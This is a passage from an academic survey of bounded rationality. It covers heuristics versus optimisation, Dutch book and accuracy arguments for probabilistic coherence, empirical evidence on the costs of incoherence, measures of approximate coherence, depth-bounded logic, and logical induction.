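Formal methods can also help a reasoner who has to work with one small world at a time. Laskey (1992), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, imagines a forecaster with a list of models too long to consider all at once. She compares her current model with one alternative at a time and keeps whichever is more probable given all the data so far. Laskey proves that if the forecaster keeps returning to every model on the list, her forecasts will almost certainly end up close to those of an agent who weighs all the models together. But this may take an extremely long time, and the forecaster has to remember all the past data. The proof also assumes that the list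 is adequate, which is in doubt in a large world.

### What the contests prove about formal norms

The models that lost these contests mostly had parameters estimated from limited data. A formal norm does not require anyone to trust such estimates completely. In the earlier example, one forecaster used a fixed guess that was off by 1, and another used the mean of n observations, each with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose a third forecaster's initial credences about the true average form a bell curve around the guess, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the observations also follow a bell curve. Conditionalization then requires her to report a weighted average of the guess and the sample mean, with a weight of n/(n + 25) on the sample mean. Her expected squared error is 25/(n + 25).

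With 25 observations, her error is 0.5, half that of either the guess or the mean. With 10, her error is 0.71, compared with 1 for the guess and 2.5 for the mean. She follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which is to use all the available evidence. Even when she has only one observation, she gives it a weight of about 4% rather than ignoring it. Using less information would not help her in this case, because she knows how far to trust the information she has.

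This defence of the norm works only if her starting credences are good. Suppose she is equally confident but her guess is off by 3. With 25 observations, her expected squared error is 2.5, while that of someone who took the mean is 1. Yet her credences are coherent and she conditionalizes perfectly. Several of the models that failed to beat 1/N consistently were also Bayesian. A reasoner needs starting credences that suit the environment, and the axioms of probability do not supply them. Researchers who study ecological rationality are right that knowledge of the environment matters. Someone who has that knowledge may even arrive at some heuristics by conditionalizing.

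The contests also use formal measures to compare the rules. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated the certainty-equivalent return from the expected utility of an investor who cares about average return and variance. If 1/N gives that investor a higher expected utility than an optimising program run on ten years of data, then 1/N is the better choice by the standard of expected utility theory. This is a reason not to advise people to run the program, but it isn't a reason to stop using expected utility to judge their results.

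Gigerenzer and Sturm consider a similar objection, that optimisation could remain the ideal even if people should use heuristics in practice. They reply that this is only a promise until someone identifies an optimising strategy with a better justification for each case. They add that where a heuristic is at least as accurate as its rivals, there is no higher standard of accuracy for the optimising strategy to meet. They conclude that no formal system is the rational solution to every problem, and that any strategy, simple or complex, is justified only for particular environments.

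Gigerenzer and Sturm's reply is convincing against anyone who recommends optimisation everywhere, but less so against someone who uses expected utility only as a measure. They accept that Markowitz's method would do best if investors could estimate its inputs without error, and they prefer 1/N because it "leads to better financial outcomes". A defender of expected utility can share that judgment about results.

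Their complaint about promises is stronger in large worlds. Nobody can say what credences an ideal agent should have about possibilities that no one has thought of. An observer can judge how a career turned out, but cannot say whether choosing it had the highest expected utility at the time, because there was never a complete list of outcomes to calculate it from.

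## What incoherence costs, and whether having less of it is better

Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, because a reasoner can have coherent credences, conditionalize perfectly and still predict badly if she started from a poor guess. Philosophers have nevertheless argued that an incoherent reasoner always has some disadvantage. Their two main arguments both apply to a reasoner who has a credence of 0.6 in a claim p and 0.6 in its denial, not-p. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so her credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

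### Two arguments for coherence

The older argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, is about betting. Suppose the agent thinks 0.60 is a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if p is true, and also for a bet that pays 1 if p is false. A bookmaker sells her both. She pays 1.20 and exactly one bet pays out, so she loses 0.20 whatever happens. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each seem fair to the agent but together are certain to lose her money. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the bets from her instead, and she would receive 0.80 and pay out 1. Nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent whose credences are coherent.

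Suppose someone thinks 0.60 is a fair price for each of two bets, exactly one of which will pay 1. She should be as willing to sell the bets at that price as to buy them. If a customer bought both from her, she would receive 1.20, pay out 1 and be certain to gain 0.20, as the philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out in 2009. Incoherence therefore exposes her to sure gains as well as sure losses, and how much it harms her depends on who trades with her.

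James Joyce's 1998 argument is based on how far an agent's credences are from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. It does not involve a bookmaker. The agent's total squared error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether p is true or false.

| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Squared error if p is true | Squared error if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
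| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate than hers in either case, so she can know they are better without knowing whether p is true. Joyce proved that, for a wide range of accuracy measures, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is certain to be more accurate.

A coherent person can still be less accurate than an incoherent one. Someone with credences of 0.2 in p and 0.8 in not-p is coherent, but does much worse than our agent if p is true. The only coherent credences in p that are certain to beat hers lie between about 0.49 and 0.51, and the guaranteed improvement is small, at most 0.02 in this case.

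Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, give a more serious example. One person is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does, while another is 99.9% sure that it does and 1% sure that it doesn't. Only the first person is coherent, but that person's squared error is about 1.96, compared with about 0.0001 for the second. A similar belief to the first person's in the South African government delayed treatment and, by one estimate, led to about 330,000 deaths. Joyce's theorem still holds, since the second person could do slightly better by becoming coherent, but that improvement is tiny compared with the benefit of having the facts right.

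### Whether anyone pays

Arkes and his co-authors also searched the research literature for evidence that incoherence harms people. One search was for *money pumps*, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap to something she prefers, and ends up with what she had at the start but less money. None of the 107 articles they found documented a person being continually exploited in this way. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 specialists for examples of harm from incoherence, and received ten studies. They thought only one deserved a closer look, and the bets in it were hypothetical.

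They found somewhat more evidence about *preference reversals*, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose a woman chooses lottery A over lottery B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she prefers, and then buy A back for $3. She now has no ticket and is $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether reversals cost people money. In one of the four, a third of participants' choices were reversals at first, but the share halved after three rounds of this kind of trading and fell below 5% after nine. In another, only 2 of 54 participants still showed reversals after three rounds. In a third study, trading did not make reversals rarer, but cut their average cost by 39%.

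Arkes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off, or that they fail to learn when it does. Pothos and Pleskac also say such evidence is lacking, at least for the incoherence people actually show. But the trading experiments partly support the Dutch book argument. Participants lost money in the way it predicts and then changed their behaviour, which suggests they regarded the reversals as mistakes. Outside the laboratory, few people get such quick and obvious feedback. In a 2010 experiment with real money but no trader to exploit the participants, reversals did not become rarer over six rounds.

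Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm doesn't show that it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or failed to publish studies that found none. Their own paper also describes a case in which incoherence appears harmful. Lawyers and law students read files from rape trials in which the main evidence was a DNA match. When the file gave the reliability of the test as conditional probabilities, 55% of the students found the defendant guilty, compared with 33% when it gave the same information as natural frequencies. Arkes and colleagues use this result to argue that courts should present evidence consistently. But if logically equivalent evidence can lead to different verdicts, other people's incoherence is harming some defendants.

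Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all economists, for estimates about the PSA test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates were coherent (consistent with one another under Bayes' rule) and accurate (consistent with the medical evidence). The correlation between coherence and accuracy was zero, and the most coherent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is compatible with Joyce's theorem, which compares a person's credences with better ones that the same person could have, not with a colleague's. The study is also a weak test of whether incoherence is harmful, because the men's beliefs about the PSA test did not explain whether they had taken it, so even a serious error might not have affected what they did.

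Arkes and colleagues go further and argue that incoherent choices are sometimes the best ones. In a 2007 model by Alasdair Houston and colleagues, an animal has to avoid starvation and predators in winter. One feeding place is safe but has little food, a second has slightly more food but a small risk of death, and a third has much more food but is also slightly risky. At moderate energy reserves, the animal should choose the second place over the first and the third over the second, but the first over the third. These preferences form a circle because the animal will face the same pair of places again, and if it can always turn to the rich place later, it can choose the safe one now.

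A defender of coherence can reply that staying safe with a rich place in reserve is a different option from staying safe with only a mediocre one in reserve. If the options are described this way, the animal's preferences are not circular. But someone who can redescribe the options whenever choices look incoherent can make almost any choices coherent. To prevent this, we have to know what the agent wants and what situation it is in, and Arkes and colleagues are right that we cannot learn that from a rule about choices alone.

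### When coherence competes with accuracy

Even if incoherence has a cost, avoiding it may cost more. Thorstad (2021), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that limited agents often have to choose between a method that gives coherent answers and one that gives good answers. He imagines someone choosing among three automatic cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
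| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A less coherent heuristic can be the better one. A buyer who always takes the cheapest car, and looks at safety only to break ties, has coherent preferences but will buy a dangerous car to save a few hundred dollars. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and then compares safety. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the prices are close and the first car is safer. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so she prefers C to A, and her preferences are circular.

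Thorstad makes a similar argument about judgment. To judge which of two cities is larger, take-the-best stops at the first cue that distinguishes them. A more cautious version stops only when one city is two cues ahead, so a single unusual feature cannot decide the comparison. Someone using this version can judge the first of three cities larger than the second, the second larger than the third, and the third larger than the first, which never happens with take-the-best.

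It is less clear that the cautious version is more accurate. Thorstad points out that the method becomes tallying as the required lead grows, and that tallying does about as well as regression in many settings. But in the contests that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran, tallying was slightly less accurate than take-the-best on new cases. Thorstad leaves a full study of the method's accuracy to others. The car buyer is therefore the better example, though it too depends on most buyers caring about safety.

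Using several methods can also produce incoherence. Suppose a shopper carefully compares two cereals, buys the better one, and keeps buying it out of habit until she next compares them. Meanwhile, its maker shrinks the box and raises the price. When she compares them again, she switches to the other cereal, although neither has changed since the previous week. Someone who uses one quick rule every week, such as buying the cereal with the best ingredients, never reverses herself like this, but she keeps paying for what is now the worse product.

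Joyce's theorem and Thorstad's argument are compatible because the theorem compares sets of credences, however they were formed, while the argument compares methods of forming them. Our agent would certainly be more accurate with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, but she needs some method of forming credences, and a method that avoided all such conflicts might give worse answers to other questions. Thorstad claims only that this happens often. His examples show how it can happen but do not establish how often it does.

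### Two programs in a cave

In *When the (Bayesian) Ideal Is Not Ideal*, Dantas (2023) tested coherent and non-coherent methods by simulation. Two computer programs explored random caves in search of gold. Some rooms contained a deadly pit and one contained a monster. A breeze suggested a pit in a neighbouring room and a stench suggested the monster, but either could be a false alarm. The Bayesian program had coherent credences about every room and updated them by conditionalization. The other program believed things, disbelieved them, or had no opinion. When it felt a breeze, for example, it concluded that the neighbouring rooms contained pits unless it had already ruled them out.

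Each program scored 1,000 for escaping with the gold and −1,000 for dying. Both averaged about 360 in the largest ordinary caves, where one room in ten had a pit and 1% of rooms had a false alarm of each kind. The Bayesian program did better when false alarms were common, averaging 94 to its rival's 78 at a rate of 30%. Conditionalization automatically adjusts for how often breezes are misleading, which the rival could not do.

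Comparing the accuracy of the programs' beliefs was harder, because one had an opinion about everything and the other did not. Dantas added up the truth, t, and the falsehood, f, in each program's beliefs. A credence of 0.7 in a true claim, for example, adds 0.7 to t and 0.3 to f. He then used two scores:

score per belief = 1,000 × (t − f) / (t + f + 0.01)

score per question = 1,000 × (t − f) / (number of questions)

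| Caves | Per belief: Bayesian | Per belief: rival | Per question: Bayesian | Per question: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 853 | 857 | 852 | 495 |
| False alarms in half the rooms | 775 | 527 | 775 | 86 |
| Pits everywhere | 918 | 978 | 918 | 80 |

The rival had the higher score per belief whenever the chance of a pit in each room was above about 35%. Exploring was then so dangerous that neither program learned much. The Bayesian program still had credences about all the rooms it had not seen, and the uncertainty of these credences lowered its average. The rival had no credences about most of those rooms. The Bayesian program always had the higher score per question.

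Dantas prefers the score per belief. He argues that the Bayesian program's extra opinions did not help it find gold, that limited minds should not fill their memories with them, and that avoiding falsehood matters more than having many true beliefs. The first two reasons are plausible in a cave that is too dangerous to explore. But this score rewards withholding opinions, so it is not surprising that the program with fewer opinions did better on it.

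The result also has little to do with the agent who has credences of 0.6 in both p and not-p. Dantas attributes the Bayesian program's weakness to the requirement that it have an opinion about everything. The simulation is therefore a better argument against requiring agents to have a credence in every claim than against requiring the credences they do have to be coherent. It also shows how much computation the first requirement takes, since the Bayesian program's computing time grew exponentially with the size of the cave, while its rival's grew only polynomially.

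### Measuring the distance from coherence

If limited agents can't be fully coherent, perhaps they should get as close as they can. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, defended an early version of this idea against critics who thought an unattainable ideal must be irrelevant to real people. He argued that such an ideal can still matter if we can make sense of better and worse approximations to it. Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, has developed the idea furthest. Jackson explains in *Settling the Unsettled* that Staffel distinguishes between two kinds of goods. Coming second for a dream job brings no benefit, but learning half a language is better than learning none. Staffel argues that coherence is the second kind of good, so getting closer to it is beneficial even for agents who fall short.

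De Bona and Staffel measure how incoherent someone is by the distance between her credences and the closest coherent ones. Suppose our agent changes her credences from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5. *Absolute distance* is the sum of the changes, 0.2. *Euclidean distance*, the ordinary straight-line distance, is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. *Chebyshev distance* is the largest single change, 0.1. *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure from information theory, depends on the ratios between the credences.

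Moving in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences improves accuracy at every step, if the measures of distance and accuracy suit each other. If our agent goes halfway, to 0.55 and 0.55, her squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.505 and her sure loss from 0.20 to 0.10. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, summarises Staffel's general result that for any incoherent credences, some move towards coherence is certain both to increase accuracy and to reduce exposure to Dutch books.

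The guarantee covers only certain ways of reducing incoherence. If our agent changed her credences to 0.1 in p and 0.8 in not-p, they would add up to 0.9, making her less incoherent. But if p is true, her squared error would rise from 0.52 to 1.45. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), De Bona and Staffel therefore say that preferring less incoherence is compatible with preferring more accuracy, but not equivalent to it.

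The choice of distance measure also matters. Credences of 0.4 and 0.6 are as close to our agent's by absolute distance as 0.5 and 0.5 are, since the changes add up to 0.2 in both cases. But if she lowers only her credence in p, to 0.4, and p is true, her squared error rises to 0.72. Moving to the nearest coherent credences can therefore increase squared error if nearness is measured by absolute distance, but not if it is measured by Euclidean distance.

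Which of two people is more incoherent can also depend on the measure used. Suppose Maya has a credence of 0.6 in each of p, not-p, q and not-q, where p and q are unrelated. Ruth has 0.65 in p and in not-p, but 0.5 in q and in not-q.

| | Maya | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance from coherence | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| Chebyshev distance | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Largest sure loss, with bets of up to 1 on each claim | 0.40 | 0.30 |
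| Largest sure loss, with bets of 1 in total | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Squared error she could certainly avoid | 0.040 | 0.045 |

Maya can lose more than Ruth if a bookmaker can bet up to a fixed amount on each claim, but Ruth can lose more if he has a fixed total to spread among the claims. Ruth also misses out on more accuracy. Each way of limiting the bets matches one of the distances, so choosing a distance also means choosing which kind of harm to count. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compared several candidates and argued that one betting measure and its matching distance are particularly suitable. The choice makes no difference when all the measures rank two people the same way, but they rank Maya and Ruth differently, so which of them is more incoherent depends on the measure.

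Any of these measures would be hard to use as a method of reasoning. A credence of 1 in each of several claims is coherent only if the claims are logically consistent, so a general method for finding the distance from coherence would also test for consistency, which is an NP-hard problem. Staffel uses the distance to evaluate credences from the outside, not as a method, and she says that her theory cannot tell a particular irrational thinker how to change their credences. Jackson finds this disappointing in an account of rationality for non-ideal people. But because of this restriction, Thorstad's argument, which is about methods, does not apply to her account.

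### The second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their *theory of the second best*. If an economy cannot meet one condition for the best outcome, meeting the others may make things worse. The same can happen with credences, as Daoust illustrates in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*. Suppose a thinker knows that the chance of p is 0.5 but cannot get her credence in p below 0.6. She can still choose her credence in not-p. A credence of 0.4 would make her coherent, but 0.5 would match the chance.

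If her credence in not-p is 0.4, her expected squared error is 0.26 for each claim, or 0.52 in total. If it is 0.5, her expected squared error is 0.26 for p and 0.25 for not-p, or 0.51 in total. She does better by staying incoherent, because coherence would require her credence in not-p to be as far off as her credence in p.

This does not contradict the guarantee about moving towards coherence. The coherent credences nearest to 0.6 and 0.5 are 0.55 and 0.45, and these would be more accurate whichever claim is true. But she cannot reach them, because she cannot lower her credence in p. The guarantee is therefore useful only to someone who can change all the credences involved.

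Staffel accepts that the second-best credences need not satisfy every norm that the thinker is still able to satisfy. She prefers to combine the norms before measuring. Here, only credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are both coherent and in line with the chance. The Euclidean distance from them is 0.10 for credences of 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.14 for credences of 0.6 and 0.4, so the measure now agrees with the accuracy scores. The alternative is to measure the violation of each norm separately and then combine the results, but this requires deciding how much weight to give each norm. Staffel's response works in this case, but it means accepting that more coherence is not always an improvement when other norms also apply.

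### Updating from a bad start

Incoherence also complicates learning. In *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (2017), Staffel shows that people with imperfect credences do not always get the best results by forming new credences as an ideal agent would. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in "H and E", 0.3 in "not-H and E", and 0.5 in E. She is already slightly incoherent, because the first two should add up to the third. When she learns E, she conditionalizes by dividing each of the first two by 0.5. Her credences in H and not-H are now both 0.6, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the discrepancy has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2.

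If she had divided by 0.6, the sum of the first two, she would have ended up with 0.5 and 0.5. Conditionalization is the right rule for someone who starts out coherent, but someone who starts out incoherent may need a different one. This limits how useful approximate coherence is as advice. The distance measures still correctly classify her new credences as worse than coherent ones would have been.

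Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that updating also causes problems for the evaluations. He compares two agents who have credences about a coin's bias, θ, which is its chance of landing tails and ranges from 0 to 1. Each agent's credences form a curve over these values, and coherence requires the area under the curve to be 1. Agent A's curve, 1/(1 − θ), has an infinite area, while Agent B's, 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), has an area of π. Both agents are incoherent, but only A is infinitely far from coherence.

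They toss the coin once. Each agent multiplies the curve by θ if the coin lands tails and by 1 − θ if it lands heads, as Bayes' rule requires.

| | Before the toss | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under A's curve | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Area under B's curve | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

After tails, B is still more coherent than A, but after heads, A is perfectly coherent and B is not. Babic thinks the result should not change which agent we consider more rational, because neither controlled the toss and both responded to it in the same way.

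However, Babic leaves out the last step of conditionalization, which is to divide the curve by its area. Without that step, even a coherent agent becomes incoherent. For example, a flat curve of height 1 has an area of ½ after either result. Babic omits the division deliberately, because it would remove this kind of incoherence whenever the area is finite. He argues that the degree of incoherence would then not matter, only whether the area is finite.

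This is a difficulty for the approximate view if the only thing wrong with someone's credences is their total. It does not apply to the person who divided by 0.5, because her credences in the parts of E did not add up to her credence in E, and Babic sets aside violations of that kind. Her violation also got worse when she updated.

A defender can also accept that luck matters. All of A's excess credence was near θ = 1, where the coin almost always lands tails. Heads is strong evidence against those values, so the toss removed the part of A's credences that was causing the problem. It would be odd to praise A for this, but a set of credences can improve without its owner deserving praise.

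### Agents without an ideal counterpart

Daoust's own objection is that some people have no ideal version of themselves to be compared with. To judge how close someone's credences are to the ideal, we normally ask what a perfectly rational agent with the same evidence would think. The evidence must be the same because someone who has seen a coin land tails should not have the same credence in heads as someone who has not looked.

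Suppose a woman gets the Linda problem wrong, reads Tversky and Kahneman's paper and realises that she has broken the conjunction rule. She becomes less confident in her answers to questions about probability and starts asking experts. This seems sensible, and it depends on her knowing that she is not ideally rational. An ideally rational agent could not know this about herself, because it would be false. So no ideal agent has all of her evidence, and we cannot judge her response by asking what an ideal agent would do.

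Daoust considers several replies. We could compare an irrational reasoner with what an ideal adviser would recommend to her, since the adviser can know that she is irrational even though an ideal version of her cannot. But such an adviser would probably recommend simple heuristics instead of conditionalization, which would not help justify the Bayesian norms. We could count how many norms she satisfies, but the second-best problem arises again. We could ignore her knowledge of her own irrationality, but some reactions to that knowledge are more reasonable than others.

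A more promising reply is to apply approximation only to norms that do not depend on evidence. Whether a set of credences is coherent depends only on the credences and the logical relations between the claims, so De Bona and Staffel can calculate the distance without imagining an ideal counterpart. Daoust accepts that this may avoid the problem, but objects that most Bayesian norms do depend on evidence. This objection doesn't affect the results about coherence, but it does count against treating every norm of ideal rationality the same way. For example, we can use distance from coherence to measure how badly the woman's credences about Linda fit together, but not to judge whether she was right to start asking experts.

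## Logics and probability theories weakened to fit limited agents

De Bona and Staffel keep full coherence as the standard and measure how far people fall short of it. Another strategy is to weaken the norms until a limited agent can satisfy them completely. "Ought implies can" would then be no objection, because the agent could do everything the norms require. But the weakened norms must still be strict enough that bad reasoning violates them.

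### Logic of limited depth

In standard logic, every claim is either true or false, whether or not anyone knows which. In *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, D'Agostino (2015) starts instead from the information a person has. She may have information that a claim is true, information that it is false, or neither. Someone who glimpses a small animal, for example, may know that it is a mouse or a chipmunk without knowing which.

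D'Agostino counts an inference as immediate if it depends only on the meaning of "and", "or", "not" or "if" and on information the person already has. From "A or B" and "not A", for example, she can immediately infer B. An inference has depth 0 if it consists entirely of such steps. Suppose the searcher knows three things:

1. If Ann is at the concert or in the museum, her phone is off.
2. If Ann is at the concert and it is the interval, her phone is on.
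3. Ann is at the concert.

The searcher infers from the third claim that Ann is at the concert or in the museum, and so, by the first, that Ann's phone is off. By the second claim, it is then false that both Ann is at the concert and it is the interval. Since Ann is at the concert, it is not the interval. The searcher never has to suppose anything she does not know.

*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni 2022) discusses a puzzle by Hector Levesque that requires depth 1. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? In experiments, over 80% of people get this wrong, most by answering that it cannot be determined.

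The answer is yes. If Anne is married, then she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, then Jack is a married person looking at her. The reasoner assumes something she does not know, then assumes the opposite, and reaches the same conclusion by immediate steps each time. If she had to make a further pair of assumptions inside one of these cases, the inference would have depth 2. In general, a conclusion follows at depth k + 1 if there is some claim A such that the conclusion follows at depth k both when we add A to the premises and when we add not-A.

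Each fixed depth is tractable. To test whether a conclusion follows at depth 0, a program needs to consider only the parts of the premises and the conclusion, and the number of steps grows no faster than n², where n is the number of symbols in them. At depth 1, the program also tries each part as a temporary assumption, which multiplies the number of steps by about n. Each further level multiplies it by about n again, so the bound for depth k is n^(k+2). The table applies this bound to 100 symbols and a computer that performs a million steps a second, ignoring constant factors.

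| Depth | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 1 | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 2 | 10⁸ | under 2 minutes |
| 5 | 10¹⁴ | about 3 years |

Every valid inference in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" has some finite depth, because a reasoner can make assumptions about each basic sentence in turn, which amounts to writing out the whole truth table. *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* (D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay) gives a general framework for depth-bounded logics, and *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) outlines an extension to "all" and "some".

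We could weaken the norm of closure to require only that people believe whatever follows from their beliefs at depth 1. But this norm is hard to keep weak, because once someone draws a conclusion at depth 1, it becomes one of her beliefs, and a second inference at depth 1 may take her to a claim that was at depth 2 from her original beliefs. To prevent this, the norm would have to treat her original beliefs differently from those she inferred.

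Depth is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A chain of a thousand immediate steps still has depth 0, though hardly anyone could follow it in their head. D'Agostino acknowledges that people can overlook even easy consequences, and that extracting them takes resources. Harman's objection about clutter still applies, because "A or B" follows immediately from A for any B.

Baldi and Hosni use depth-bounded logic to build degrees of belief. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are yellow or green, in unknown proportions. Under the usual axioms, someone who is two-thirds sure of drawing a yellow or green ball must divide that two-thirds between the two colours. Baldi and Hosni drop this requirement, so that having no information about a claim differs from having information against it. They prove that their degrees of belief can approximate any coherent set of credences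 as the depth increases. With some restrictions, the main reasoning tasks are tractable at each fixed depth.

### Coherence with recognised facts

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a simpler change in response to Savage's puzzle about the digit of π. He required coherence only with the logical truths and incompatibilities that the person has recognised. Savage's bettor has recognised that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, but not which one, so she may keep her credence of 0.1 in each. Hacking did not assume that a person recognises everything that follows from what she knows. She may know p and "if p then q" without ever having put them together, like the microbiologists who knew about moulds and clear spots.

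Weaker versions of the two arguments for coherence still apply. A bookmaker who had computed the digit could sell the bettor bets that were certain to lose, but the bettor could not know that they were. No set of bets at her prices loses in all ten of the outcomes she has not ruled out. Her total squared error is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90 whichever digit is correct, and no other set of credences would do better in all ten cases.

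In 2021, Richard Pettigrew extended Hacking's idea with an account of how people should change their credences when they learn a logical fact, and of when it is irrational not to know one. He still thinks an ideal agent should be logically omniscient.

In 1983, Daniel Garber weakened coherence in a different way to explain how an old observation can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for it. Conditionalizing on the orbit would have changed nothing, since physicists were already certain of it. Garber argued that they learned a logical fact, that the theory (T) implies the observation (E). He treated "T implies E" as a basic sentence that people can be uncertain about, and required only that someone who is sure of both T and "T implies E" also be sure of E.

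Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in the theory. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it will turn out to imply the orbit if it is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. When she learns that it does, her credence in the theory should rise to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56

But Garber still required his agents to know every truth that a truth table can establish, including those involving his new sentences. Checking such truths is intractable, so his agents are less idealised but still not feasible.

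Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring argued in 2020 that some earlier proposals merely replace logical omniscience with another idealisation, while others give up logical competence altogether. Their own theory ties the constraints on a person's credences to what she can infer with her limited resources. She therefore cannot escape criticism by never thinking, as she could if her credences had to cohere only with facts she has recognised. However, the theory requires a prior account of what she can infer.

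### Logical induction

Coherence with recognised facts also places few constraints on an agent's credences before she recognises the relevant facts. Savage's bettor could have a credence of 0.91 that the digit is 7 and 0.01 for each of the other nine digits. These credences fit everything she has recognised, even though she has no reason to favour 7.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a criterion for credences in unproved claims. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices. If her credence in a sentence is 0.6 on a given day, anyone can buy or sell a share in that sentence for 60 cents that day. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process adds proved theorems to a list. Traders use the history of prices to decide what to buy and sell. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can compute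 its trading strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader exploits the market if the possible value of the trader's holdings has no upper limit while the possible losses stay within a fixed amount. A value is possible if it is compatible with the theorems proved so far. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem is proved, each share is worth $1, so the trader's gains grow by 50 cents a day without limit. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

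This criterion is weaker than that of the Dutch book argument, which rules out every set of bets certain to lose, however hard the bets are to find. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy the weaker criterion. Each day, their program takes one more trader from a list of all the efficient traders and adds it to a single combined trader. It limits each trader's losses and gives less weight to those later in the list. On day n, it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true. The total gain can therefore never exceed ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none can.

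The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges and that the limiting prices are coherent. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove the individual cases. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer to run on larger inputs. The inductor comes to give a high credence to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if running the program on that input would take far longer. If remote digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, its credence that the nth digit is 7 approaches 10% as n grows.

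Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". To find each day's prices, it searches possible lists of prices one by one and checks each list against every way the sentences could be true or false. The number of ways grows exponentially with the number of sentences, which is the same problem that makes truth tables unusable.

Some of the difficulty would remain even with a faster program. No program can calculate, for every sentence, a deadline after which its price will stay close to 1 if the sentence is provable. Such a program would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do in general. We could search for a proof while watching for a price that was too low after its deadline. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1, so one of the two searches would always end.

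The criterion also permits any finite number of mistakes. A reasoner could price "2 + 2 = 5" at 99 cents for a million days and still be a logical inductor, as long as she did well enough afterwards. The criterion therefore rules out giving 7 a credence of 0.91 for every remote digit, but it doesn't rule out the bettor's credence of 0.91 for this particular digit.

### Learning to choose

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take a similar approach to choice. Their agent faces a series of decisions. In each one, she chooses an option and estimates the reward she will get. She also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward for it. The set might be, for example, all the hypotheses that a program can compute within some time limit.

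Under the theory, an agent must meet two requirements. In the long run, her average estimate must not be higher than her average reward. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than she estimates, she must have evidence against it. She must keep testing its recommendations, and the total amount by which the rewards in those tests fall short of its predictions must grow without limit.

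Suppose that on each occasion she can either bet on a remote binary digit of π, for a reward of 1 or 0, or take a known sum x between 0 and 1. One hypothesis recommends taking x and predicts a reward of x. Its predictions are always correct, so she cannot keep rejecting it, and eventually her estimates must be at least x. Another recommends betting and predicts a reward of 0.49. If she cannot predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is more than this hypothesis predicts. The same is true for any prediction below 0.5. In the limit, her estimates must therefore be at least the larger of 0.5 and x, and her average rewards must match them. She can achieve this only by betting when x is below 0.5 and taking x when it is above 0.5, on all but a vanishing share of occasions.

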